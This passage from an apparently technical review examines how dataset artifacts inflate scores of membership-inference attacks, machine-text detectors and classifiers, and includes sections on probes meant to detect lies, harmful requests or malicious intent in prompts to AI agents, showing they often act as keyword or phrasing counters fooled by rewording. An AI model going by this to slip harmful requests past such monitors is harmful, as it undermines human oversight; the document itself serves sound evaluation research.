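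An attack can benefit from differences in date even if it isn't designed to detect them. A model that finished training in 2022 tends to assign low probabilities to names and events from 2023, so older pages can look like members even if the model never trained on them.

The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples in each dataset, while many published attacks use none. But regardless of which scores higher, if a classifier can score well without the model, an attack's high score on that dataset isn't evidence that the attack used information from the model. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the attacks detect nothing, either.

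*FiMMIA* (2025) ran its own model-free baselines on several newer benchmarks and found large differences between members and non-members in most of them, but hardly any in LAION-MI. This is compatible with the earlier result for LAION-MI, because *FiMMIA* used an average measure, the AUROC, while Das and colleagues looked for the few captions whose text showed which group they came from.

### Matched texts and blind models

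Das and colleagues recommended testing attacks on models whose developers had split the data at random. *CheckMIABench* (2026) gets a similar split from an ordinary training run. Developers shuffle the data before training, so a model saved partway through has seen a random part of it. The texts it has seen are members and the rest are non-members. This works only if the developer publishes the training order and the intermediate models.

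*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used the open model family OLMo 2 and chose members that matched the non-members in length and word frequencies, and where possible in date and quality. A blind classifier that counted words then had an average AUROC of 0.50. The best attack averaged 0.68, and the 15 attacks that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. The best of these, also one of the oldest and simplest, compares how improbable a text is under the model with how small a compression program can make it.

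When Shi and colleagues undid the matching, scores changed by up to 0.42. On one set of web pages about mathematics, using the unmatched members raised one attack's AUROC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. A badly built test can therefore make a useful attack look useless, as well as the reverse.

Their matching may have introduced a small artifact. They discarded non-members that shared many 13-token sequences with the training data, but could not apply an equivalent filter to the members. Texts full of stock phrases could therefore remain among the members but not the non-members. Any language model assigns stock phrases a high probability. A classifier that only counts words, trained on at most about a thousand texts of each kind, might not detect the difference.

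If the signal from a single text is weak, researchers can combine the signals from a whole dataset, which *Excess Separability* (2026) describes as a much easier statistical problem. This is called dataset inference. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, applied it to models that fill in missing values in tables, and they added a new control. As well as the model under suspicion, they ran their whole procedure on a "blind" model that had trained on none of the datasets, and kept the original labels. Anything the procedure detects in the blind model must come from differences between the datasets. They count only the excess as evidence of training:

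excess = AUROC with the suspected model − AUROC with the blind model

When the suspected model was one from the software company SAP, the AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.69 for the blind model. Without the control, an auditor might have attributed the whole 0.99 to leakage. For a second model, TabDPT, the figures were 0.695 and 0.611, but the excess over the blind model disappeared when Wahdany and colleagues replaced the procedure's final classifier with logistic regression. Two other models had little or no excess.

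The subtraction assumes that both models respond equally to differences between the datasets. That may not hold, because SAP's model learned from real tables and the blind model learned from synthetic ones. A copy of SAP's model trained without the suspect datasets would be a better control, but an outside auditor could rarely get one.

Not all studies take these precautions yet. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, a review from November 2026, found that studies still repeatedly used members and non-members collected after the fact.

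### Line breaks in human abstracts

Detectors of machine-written text have a similar problem. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten sets of scientific texts from six public resources. Each set pairs human texts with texts that a language model wrote from scratch, usually given a title or prompt.

The classifier was a logistic regression trained on 27 surface features, including the lengths of words and sentences and the rates of punctuation, digits, capitals, double spaces and line breaks. None of the features identifies a word, so the classifier can't use a text's topic or vocabulary. The metric was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most of a class and is usually right when it names that class. With equal numbers of human and machine texts,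 a program that always gives the same answer has a macro-F1 of 0.333.

The next table covers six of the ten sets. The last column is based on only four formatting features: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

| Texts | Macro-F1, 27 features | Macro-F1 after normalising format | AUROC, formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
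| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

The human arXiv abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files. Their median line was 76 characters long, which fits the old convention of 80-character lines. The machine abstracts were unbroken blocks of text, with a median line of about 480 characters. In the M4 and SemEval sets, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine ones. Labeling each SemEval abstract as human or machine by checking for a double space would be right 99% of the time.

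The three arXiv sets are not independent evidence, because SemEval-2024 built on M4 and COLING-2025 built on SemEval-2024. The difference in double spaces had been removed from the COLING version, but 90.6% of its human abstracts still had line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine ones.

GPABench2 and CHEAT have almost no such difference. Classifiers can still separate their human and machine texts almost perfectly by vocabulary, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy point to a difference in average word length. They treat this as a real difference in style, so a benchmark can be easy for reasons other than formatting artifacts.

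### Changing the format and keeping the words

These scores show what a detector could use, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested what existing detectors do use by making *format counterfactuals*, versions of a text that differ only in spacing and punctuation. A program strips a machine-written text to plain single-spaced prose, then adds line breaks, double spaces, curly quotes and dashes at the rates it measured in the dataset's human texts. To guarantee that the words are unchanged, it checks that the letters and digits of the two versions are identical.

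A detector might change its answer after any edit, whatever the edit's direction. Each text therefore also gets a placebo, in which the program strips the format and adds back the one typical of the *machine* texts. The Artifact Reliance Score considers only the machine texts that the detector originally caught:

net reliance = share reversed by human format − share reversed by machine format

Voznyuk and Grabovoy prefer a second measure, which needs no threshold and includes every machine text, whether or not the detector caught it:

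net score drop = average drop under human format − average drop under machine format

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a detector calls a text machine-written if its score is at least 0.5, and five machine-written abstracts get these scores:

| Abstract | Original | Human format | Machine format (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
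| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The detector originally catches abstracts A to D. The human format reverses three of those four correct decisions and the placebo reverses one, so the net reliance on the format is 75% − 25% = 50%. The average score over all five abstracts falls by 0.31 under the human format and by 0.04 under the placebo, a net drop of only 0.27.

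The paper's abstract mixes up these two quantities. It gives 20–27% as the share of a public detector's correct decisions that rewrapping reverses, but the results show that this is the average drop in score, 0.20 to 0.27. The share of reversed decisions was 42% to 58%. These are the results for three public detectors on the arXiv abstracts, none of which had trained on these benchmarks:

| Detector | Machine abstracts caught originally | Net share of correct decisions reversed | Net drop in average score |
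|---|---|---|---|
| A ChatGPT detector released with the HC3 dataset | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

The HC3 detector missed most of the machine abstracts even before any edit. Net reversals were roughly 14% to 21% of all machine abstracts.

RADAR, a detector trained against a program that rewrites text to escape detection, showed no reliance on format by the preferred measure. It reversed some decisions, but the share reversed is based only on the abstracts it had originally detected, which were a minority. Voznyuk and Grabovoy warn that these may be the abstracts whose original format looked most machine-like, which would inflate the effect.

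The IDMGSP introductions provide a good check on the method because line breaks there indicate a machine author. About 24% of the machine texts have them and none of the human texts do. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, the *machine* format should cause more errors on this dataset. It did, reversing 41.8% of correct decisions, compared with 7.9% for the human format. On CHEAT, where the formats hardly differ, the net effect was close to zero. A general sensitivity to editing would not produce this pattern.

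Giving human texts the machine format, however, changed at most 2% of correct decisions. Line breaks therefore made these detectors more likely to classify a text as human, but their absence had little effect.

### What normalising the format repairs

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also trained their own detectors, including one based on RoBERTa, whose tokens preserve line breaks. After training on arXiv abstracts, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.995 to 0.997 on new abstracts from the same set. It scored 0.333 on each of the four benchmarks without the formatting clue, which is what a program that always gives the same answer would score.

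Stripping the formatting before training raised this score to an average of 0.652. Performance on new arXiv abstracts fell by 0.225, but most of that loss was accuracy the detector had gained from line breaks. Detectors trained on sets with little difference in formatting barely changed.

Across all ten sets, removing line breaks helped less. It narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks from 0.320 to 0.216, but mostly by lowering scores on familiar texts. The average on unfamiliar ones rose only from 0.662 to 0.692. A second model, DeBERTa, discards line breaks when it splits text into tokens, so it couldn't have learned this clue. It averaged 0.649 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Removing line breaks therefore prevents the worst failure but doesn't produce a detector that works well on every benchmark.

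Another repair gave less weight to training examples that the 27-feature classifier already got right. The classifier got nearly all of the SemEval abstracts right, and the new detector gave the same answer every time. As the equal-loss argument suggests, reweighting needs examples in which the artifact predicts the wrong label.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend publishing the surface classifier's score with every new benchmark. Across their ten sets, the HC3 detector relied more on format when the score was higher (ρ = 0.94). The score did not predict how badly detectors trained on a set would do elsewhere (ρ = −0.16), though ten sets are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

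### Smaller effects in other data

*RAID*, an earlier benchmark by Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), collected over 6 million machine-written texts from 11 models, in genres including news, recipes and poetry, and tested 12 existing detectors. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report that the RAID team had noticed formatting clues, such as numbered lists in generated recipes and regular line breaks, but estimated that these had little effect on detection.

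Both results can be right. How much formatting reveals about a text's origin depends on how people collected the texts, and RAID's human texts came from different sources. RAID also tested existing detectors without training new ones on its data, so an artifact in the data could help only detectors that already relied on it. A detector trained on the arXiv sets, by contrast, could learn the line breaks directly.

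RAID also included an attack that inserted extra spaces between characters. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, the extra spaces lowered the share of machine texts caught by 0.3 percentage points for GPTZero, a commercial detector, and by 16.8 points for GLTR, an older method. Like the counterfactuals, these results suggest that detectors differ in how much they rely on formatting.

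In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (March 2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. On PAN CLEF, a benchmark of essays, news and fiction, the most important feature was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a compression program could shrink the text. They concluded that the classifiers had learned patterns specific to each dataset rather than general signs of machine authorship.

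The evidence about paragraphs is fairly strong. In COLING, human texts that the classifier labelled correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs. Human texts that it misclassified as machine-written had a median of 1, the same as correctly labelled machine texts. Pudasaini and colleagues call paragraph count a formatting artifact because it depends on how a website or a copying program breaks up a text.

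Their evidence from transfer is weaker. One classifier's F1 fell from 0.969 on PAN CLEF to 0.672 on COLING. But machines wrote 6,280 of the 10,000 COLING texts analysed for errors, so always answering "machine" would give an F1 of 0.77 on those texts. Their best classifier trained on COLING itself reached only about 0.80.

The most important PAN CLEF feature, which they define as an entropy, also seems to have a problem. It averages about 2.2 in PAN CLEF but 12 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 different parts of speech, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. If the classifiers used these values, part of the drop had nothing to do with writing.

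### Text that is too typical

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, May 2026) offers a rival diagnosis. It argues that detectors measure *typicality*, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model. Typicality does correlate with machine authorship. Among texts of similar length, 74% to 98% of the output of recent commercial models was more predictable than the median text by a professional human writer. But polished human prose is predictable too, so a detector that measures typicality will flag careful writers.

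Smirnov's main detector gave the median formal essay by a native English speaker a 99.5% chance of being machine-written, but gave only a 10.5% chance to machine text generated at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often.

An ideal detector would compare two probabilities:

Λ(x) = p(x | machine) / p(x | human)

A formal essay is fairly probable both as machine output and as human writing, so the ratio of the two probabilities need not be high. A score based only on predictability roughly estimates the first probability and ignores the second. Smirnov tested this by measuring how often various scores ranked formal human essays as more machine-like than informal human writing. One score based only on predictability did so 91% of the time, compared with 33% for Fast-DetectGPT and 45% for Binoculars, which both adjust for how predictable a text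 of that kind would normally be.

Two experiments changed typicality more directly. Raising the temperature made 86 of 100 previously detected machine texts pass as human. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers raised the essays' scores by 0.15 to 0.21, while editing clean newspaper articles had almost no effect. Using a grammar checker may therefore make a writer more likely to be flagged.

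In a third experiment, Smirnov compared human and machine texts with the same typicality, and the AUROC on unfamiliar models fell from 0.85 to 0.58. This result is harder to interpret because Smirnov measured typicality along a direction in the detector's activations that lies close to the one separating human from machine text. Matching texts along such a direction would hurt detection whatever the direction represents. Matching them by an outside language model's measure of predictability lowered the AUROC only to 0.83.

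Smirnov argues that nobody can remove the unfairness without losing the ability to detect text from new models, because both depend on typicality. None of the repairs tested, including methods for erasing a direction from a model's activations, avoided the trade-off. Smirnov also compared 56 published detectors and found none that was both fair to formal writers and good at recognising unfamiliar models. The correlation between the two was −0.85. The comparison leaves out 20 detectors that were weak on both counts. If the correlation was calculated without them, it overstates the trade-off.

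Binoculars is a partial exception, since it isn't more likely to flag formal writing. But at the same rate of false alarms, it caught 15.9% of texts from unfamiliar models, while Smirnov's own classifier caught 96.6%.

### Which evidence fits which diagnosis

Only the formatting account explains why the RoBERTa detector failed completely on benchmarks without line breaks and recovered when Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised its training data. But formatting can't explain why classifiers so easily separate the texts in GPABench2 and CHEAT, or why machine text generated at a higher temperature is harder to detect. Two results from RAID also fit typicality better. Penalising a model for repeating words, which makes its text less predictable, lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points, and swapping in synonyms lowered Binoculars' performance by 36 points. In the study by Pudasaini and colleagues,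 paragraph count fits the formatting account, while compressibility is closer to typicality, since repetitive text is both compressible and predictable.

The HC3 detector appears in both investigations and shows both faults. Line breaks reversed about half of its correct decisions on the arXiv abstracts, and it flagged 56% of formal essays at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts. The two faults might be related, because a line break in the middle of a sentence probably makes a text less predictable. But if predictability fully explained the effect of line breaks, removing them from human texts should have made those texts look more machine-like, and it almost never changed the detector's decision. Researchers could test the link by checking whether each abstract's change in predictability accounts for its change in score.

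The distinction between an artifact and a real correlate is also not clear-cut here. How well typicality matches the label depends on the choice of human examples, even though typicality itself is not an accident of collection. Smirnov's detectors used HC3, whose writing is much less formal than the essays they later flagged, as their human reference. The only remedy Smirnov found was to add formal human writing to the training data. This moves towards a crossed design by supplying texts that are typical but human, but someone has to collect and label such texts for every group of writers.

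### False accusations

If a detector flags a student's essay, the student may be punished for cheating and has little way to prove they wrote it. According to Pudasaini and colleagues, Turnitin reports that its detector, which is widely used in education, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents. At a rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 10,000 out of a million essays that students wrote themselves.

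A false-alarm rate also depends on whose writing the company measured. One of Smirnov's detectors flagged 40% of formal essays at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the reference texts. It flagged 5.5% of the essays at a threshold that caught 90% of machine text from a familiar source, but it had to flag 69% of them to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models. Setting a separate threshold for formal essays helps their writers, but in some of Smirnov's tests the errors moved to another group.

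A detector can score well on a benchmark and still flag many human texts as machine-written. Pudasaini and colleagues' best classifier on PAN CLEF had an F1 of 0.973 but flagged 6% of human texts. On COLING, the classifier with an F1 of about 0.80 flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. F1 for the machine class can be fairly high even when a detector flags most human texts, as long as most of the test texts are machine-written.

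Researchers disagree about whose writing is most at risk of being mistaken for machine text. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier evidence of bias against non-native English writers and consider their own results consistent with it. Smirnov found that detectors could separate non-native essays from machine text fairly well, and that formal essays by native speakers were the hardest to protect. The studies used different detectors and thresholds, so each group may be at risk from different products. Rewriting is not much of a defence. Smirnov estimates that some formal essays would have to become less typical than 76% of ordinary human writing to avoid being flagged.

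Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of these detectors for discipline or punishment. Pudasaini and colleagues would allow a score as one piece of evidence, alongside drafts and a human review, but want institutions to ban automatic penalties. Normalising line breaks would not remove the need for this caution, because a detector that does not use formatting can still flag someone's writing for being too smooth.

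## Searching for artifacts nobody has named (2019–2026)

Most of the tests so far check for a feature someone already suspects, such as length, line breaks or obedience, using examples in which that feature no longer matches the label. These tests miss artifacts nobody has thought of. For example, the lie detector passed every named test on Gemma 4 but still failed when both answers shared a persona prompt. Researchers have therefore also tried to find artifacts without choosing a suspected feature first.

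### Random labels

In 2019 most researchers who trained probes wanted to know what language models represent about grammar. A typical probe read a model's activations at a word and predicted the word's part of speech. A high score could mean that the activations represented parts of speech, or that the probe recognised each word and had memorised its usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these explanations by training the same kind of probe on nonsense. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 in the real task, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

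selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

These are their results for ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three score equally well on the real tags, but the large network could have memorised most of those tags, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal model for that task only memorises each word's tag.

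The control has a more basic gap when it comes to construction artifacts. It measures what a probe can learn by itself, but an artifact is a real feature of the data that the activations may represent clearly. For example, a linear probe that detects only whether a prompt told the model to be dishonest would get 100% on the usual honest/dishonest data. If a researcher then gives each fact a random label, the same under both instructions, the instruction no longer helps, and a probe that can't memorise the facts scores about 50%. The probe's selectivity is then about 50 points, the maximum for a two-way task, even though it doesn't detect lies.

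### Proposing features and testing them

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for the features themselves. Its main test used 5,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the inference dataset in which the hypothesis alone gives clues to the label.

GPT-4o read small batches of pairs without their labels and proposed 625 superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair. One program, for example, checks whether the hypothesis contains "no", "never" or another negation. After a second model checked the programs and the researchers merged duplicates, 172 remained.

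Next, they run every program on the data and compare its output with the labels. The measure is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the label when the feature is present / odds of the label when it is absent

The odds ratio for negation and contradiction was 2.86. Contradictions made up 53% of the pairs with a negated hypothesis and about 28% of the others, as calculated from the published figures. Testing 172 features against three labels means 516 tests, some of which would appear significant by chance. The researchers therefore used Fisher's exact test for each association, corrected for the number of tests, and required every association to appear again in a held-out 30% of the pairs. They kept the ten features with the best combined score for strength and frequency.

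Last comes the intervention, since a classifier need not use everything that correlates with the label. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove a feature while keeping the label correct. The program confirms that the feature is gone, and another model labels the new pair without being told the intended answer. The effect on the classifier is

Δp = p(label | rewritten pair) − p(label | original pair)

A feature counts as used if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites from two tasks and found that 94 still had the right label.

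BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. The feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, paired a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. The test did not show that either classifier used this feature, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it.

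That is true in general, but this feature is a poor example. It was so rare that only 27 rewrites were usable, and BERT's probability still fell by 7.4 points, nearly as much as for negation, which had 421 rewrites. The difference between the two classifiers is better evidence. When the premise contained a word such as "there" or "is" and the hypothesis contained "no" or "none", removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by 6.8 points but hardly affected RoBERTa.

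The rewrites are imperfect counterfactuals. GPT-4o usually removed every listed feature in a pair, so part of a drop may be caused by a different feature. It also wrote only one side of each comparison, a problem avoided in the counterfactual pairs for reward models, where both sides were rewritten. A test on film reviews is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-4o's rewrites changed a BERT sentiment classifier's results by less than one point on average.

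The film reviews were meant as a case where the intervention should find nothing. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" had odds ratios of about 5, but none of the 13 features tested counted as used by the classifier. The researchers expected this because such words express the property the classifier is meant to detect. But a rewrite that drops "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to express the dislike another way. The result therefore shows that the classifier didn't depend on those particular words, but not that it ignored them.

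MultiNLI is a poor test of how well the method finds artifacts that nobody has named. The ten features were variants of word overlap, negation and hypothesis length, all of which researchers had described years earlier. GPT-4o's training data probably included those descriptions, and the published prompt mentions word overlap and length ratios as things a program could compute.

A somewhat harder test used online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Without seeing the dataset's identity annotations, the search found mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation that covered six of the eight annotated groups. It also found frequent use of "you", which the annotations don't cover. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by nine of the features raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by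 hand.

### Preference data and the limits of a program

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on *RewardBench 2*, the test set for reward models. Among the features that passed were these:

| Part of the test set | Feature of the response | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected responses | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected responses | 6.1 |
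| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen responses | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen responses | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen responses | 2.8 |

The paper describes these as known biases of reward models, but it didn't test any reward models, so it only shows correlations in a test set. Some may not be artifacts, since a chatbot should refuse some requests and polite refusals contain apologies. The maths phrase is more suspicious because it doesn't affect whether a solution is right. Whichever model wrote the correct solutions may have used it often.

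A feature also has to be something that a short program can compute from the text, such as blank lines, double spaces or the word "sleeping". The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out topic, style and anything that depends on meaning. Such a program could hardly have captured the difference in voice between the assistant's true answers and the personas' false ones in the lie-detector tests.

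Searches that describe features in ordinary language can find more kinds of artifacts. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose candidate biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing and responses with invented content. A program could detect only the spacing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used counterfactual changes to filter proposed explanations, and found candidates such as prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

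The drawback is that a model then has to judge whether each feature is present. Ravuru and Srivastava compared such judgments with a program's output. The best model they tried agreed with the program 94% of the time overall, but only 85% when a feature combined several conditions.

### Shortcut detectives

Some artifacts are easier to show with examples than to describe. X-ray machines, for example, produce images with different contrast and sharpness, and these differences affect the whole picture, including the parts that show disease. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect the artifact itself.

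Researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart can't learn anything about disease, since none of the images shows any. They trained a second network the same way, changing sharpness instead of contrast.

The researchers then tested each detective in two ways. The first test used a COVID-19 dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals in the same months, so the detective should do no better than chance. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. For the second test, the researchers added the artifact to one class. The AUROC was 1.00 when they altered the positive images and 0.00, a perfect inversion, when they altered the negative ones.

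On COVIDx, a widely used public collection, the certified detectives separated X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it, with AUROCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also trained two ordinary COVID-19 detectors:

| Training data | AUROC on its own test set | AUROC on three other collections |
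|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Same hospitals, same months | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

COVIDx may contain other artifacts too, so this doesn't prove that the first detector used contrast or sharpness. But researchers can run the detectives on a new collection before training a COVID-19 detector on it.

Unlike UNMASK, this method requires researchers to start with a particular artifact they suspect. But the artifact can be one that nobody could write down as a rule, as long as researchers can add it to an image. Adding the artifact also lets them check whether the test can detect it, which a search through proposed features doesn't do by itself.

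### Deleting the telltale words

For text, researchers can delete the most predictive words and measure how well a detector still performs. This comes closer to searching for artifacts nobody has named, since the data determine which words to delete. *The Illusion of Intent*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this with linear probes for malicious intent in requests to AI agents. Across several language models, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, and the paper's title describes them as "sophisticated keyword counters".

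The drop shows that the probes' scores depended heavily on the deleted words. But a score below 0.10 means the ranking is inverted, whereas a lost signal would give about 0.5. So the edited prompts still differ in some way that the probes respond to, but in the wrong direction.

The editing itself might have created that difference. If malicious prompts contained more of the predictive words, they lost more text, and the probe may give low scores to short or broken sentences. Deleting as many random words from each prompt as the edit removed would help test this, as the placebo edits did for detectors of machine-written text.

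Deleting words can also remove the evidence of intent. If we delete "steals" from the request "Write a program that steals saved passwords", no reader could tell what the program is for, so even a perfect detector of intent would fail. We would therefore expect a large drop in performance whether a detector counts keywords or understands the request.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones, with accuracy above 98%. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well in most cases. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless.

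That is hard to explain by keywords, since the word "bomb" was gone. The probes had evidently learned how prompts in the harmful collections are phrased. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes got 83% to 100% of them right, which fits this explanation. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too would be a useful control, because the probes might score anything in GPT-4o's style as harmless. The probes also responded to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set with questions such as how to kill a Python process.

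### The same words with different intent

Pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary avoid the loss of evidence. An invented example is "Delete the logs before the auditors read them" and "Let the auditors read the logs before you delete them". A word counter should score the two about equally, but the difference in intent remains. *The Illusion of Intent* used pairs of this kind to find further weaknesses in standard probes. It also proposes training probes on such pairs, which made the probes more robust in a preliminary pilot.

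Giving both classes the same vocabulary removes only one kind of clue. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes still separated the two classes, but they did much worse on OR-Bench, whose harmful and harmless prompts were written using a different method. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. The probes may have learned something about how the XSTest prompts were written, although the two sets may also differ in what they count as unsafe.

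Probes do not always rely on vocabulary alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. Accuracy fell from 83% to 39% for a word-counting classifier and from 94% to 60% for the probes for Llama 3.1 8B. The probes had therefore learned more than vocabulary, though part of their original accuracy probably came from it.

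### When a search finds nothing

In one part of *RewardBench 2*, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, UNMASK proposed 95 candidate features and none passed the statistical test. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether the responses contain no superficial clue or only clues that their programs can't express. A clue might also be too rare or weak to pass the test, or GPT-4o may never have proposed it. When the researchers repeated the MultiNLI search with a different model proposing features, the final ten lacked two of the features that combine premise and hypothesis.

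An empty result therefore applies only to the features the search tried. Planting known artifacts and counting how many the search recovers would show how sensitive it is, but only to artifacts like the planted ones, and researchers can't plant artifacts they haven't thought of. For example, a search that finds every planted phrase might still miss a difference in tone.
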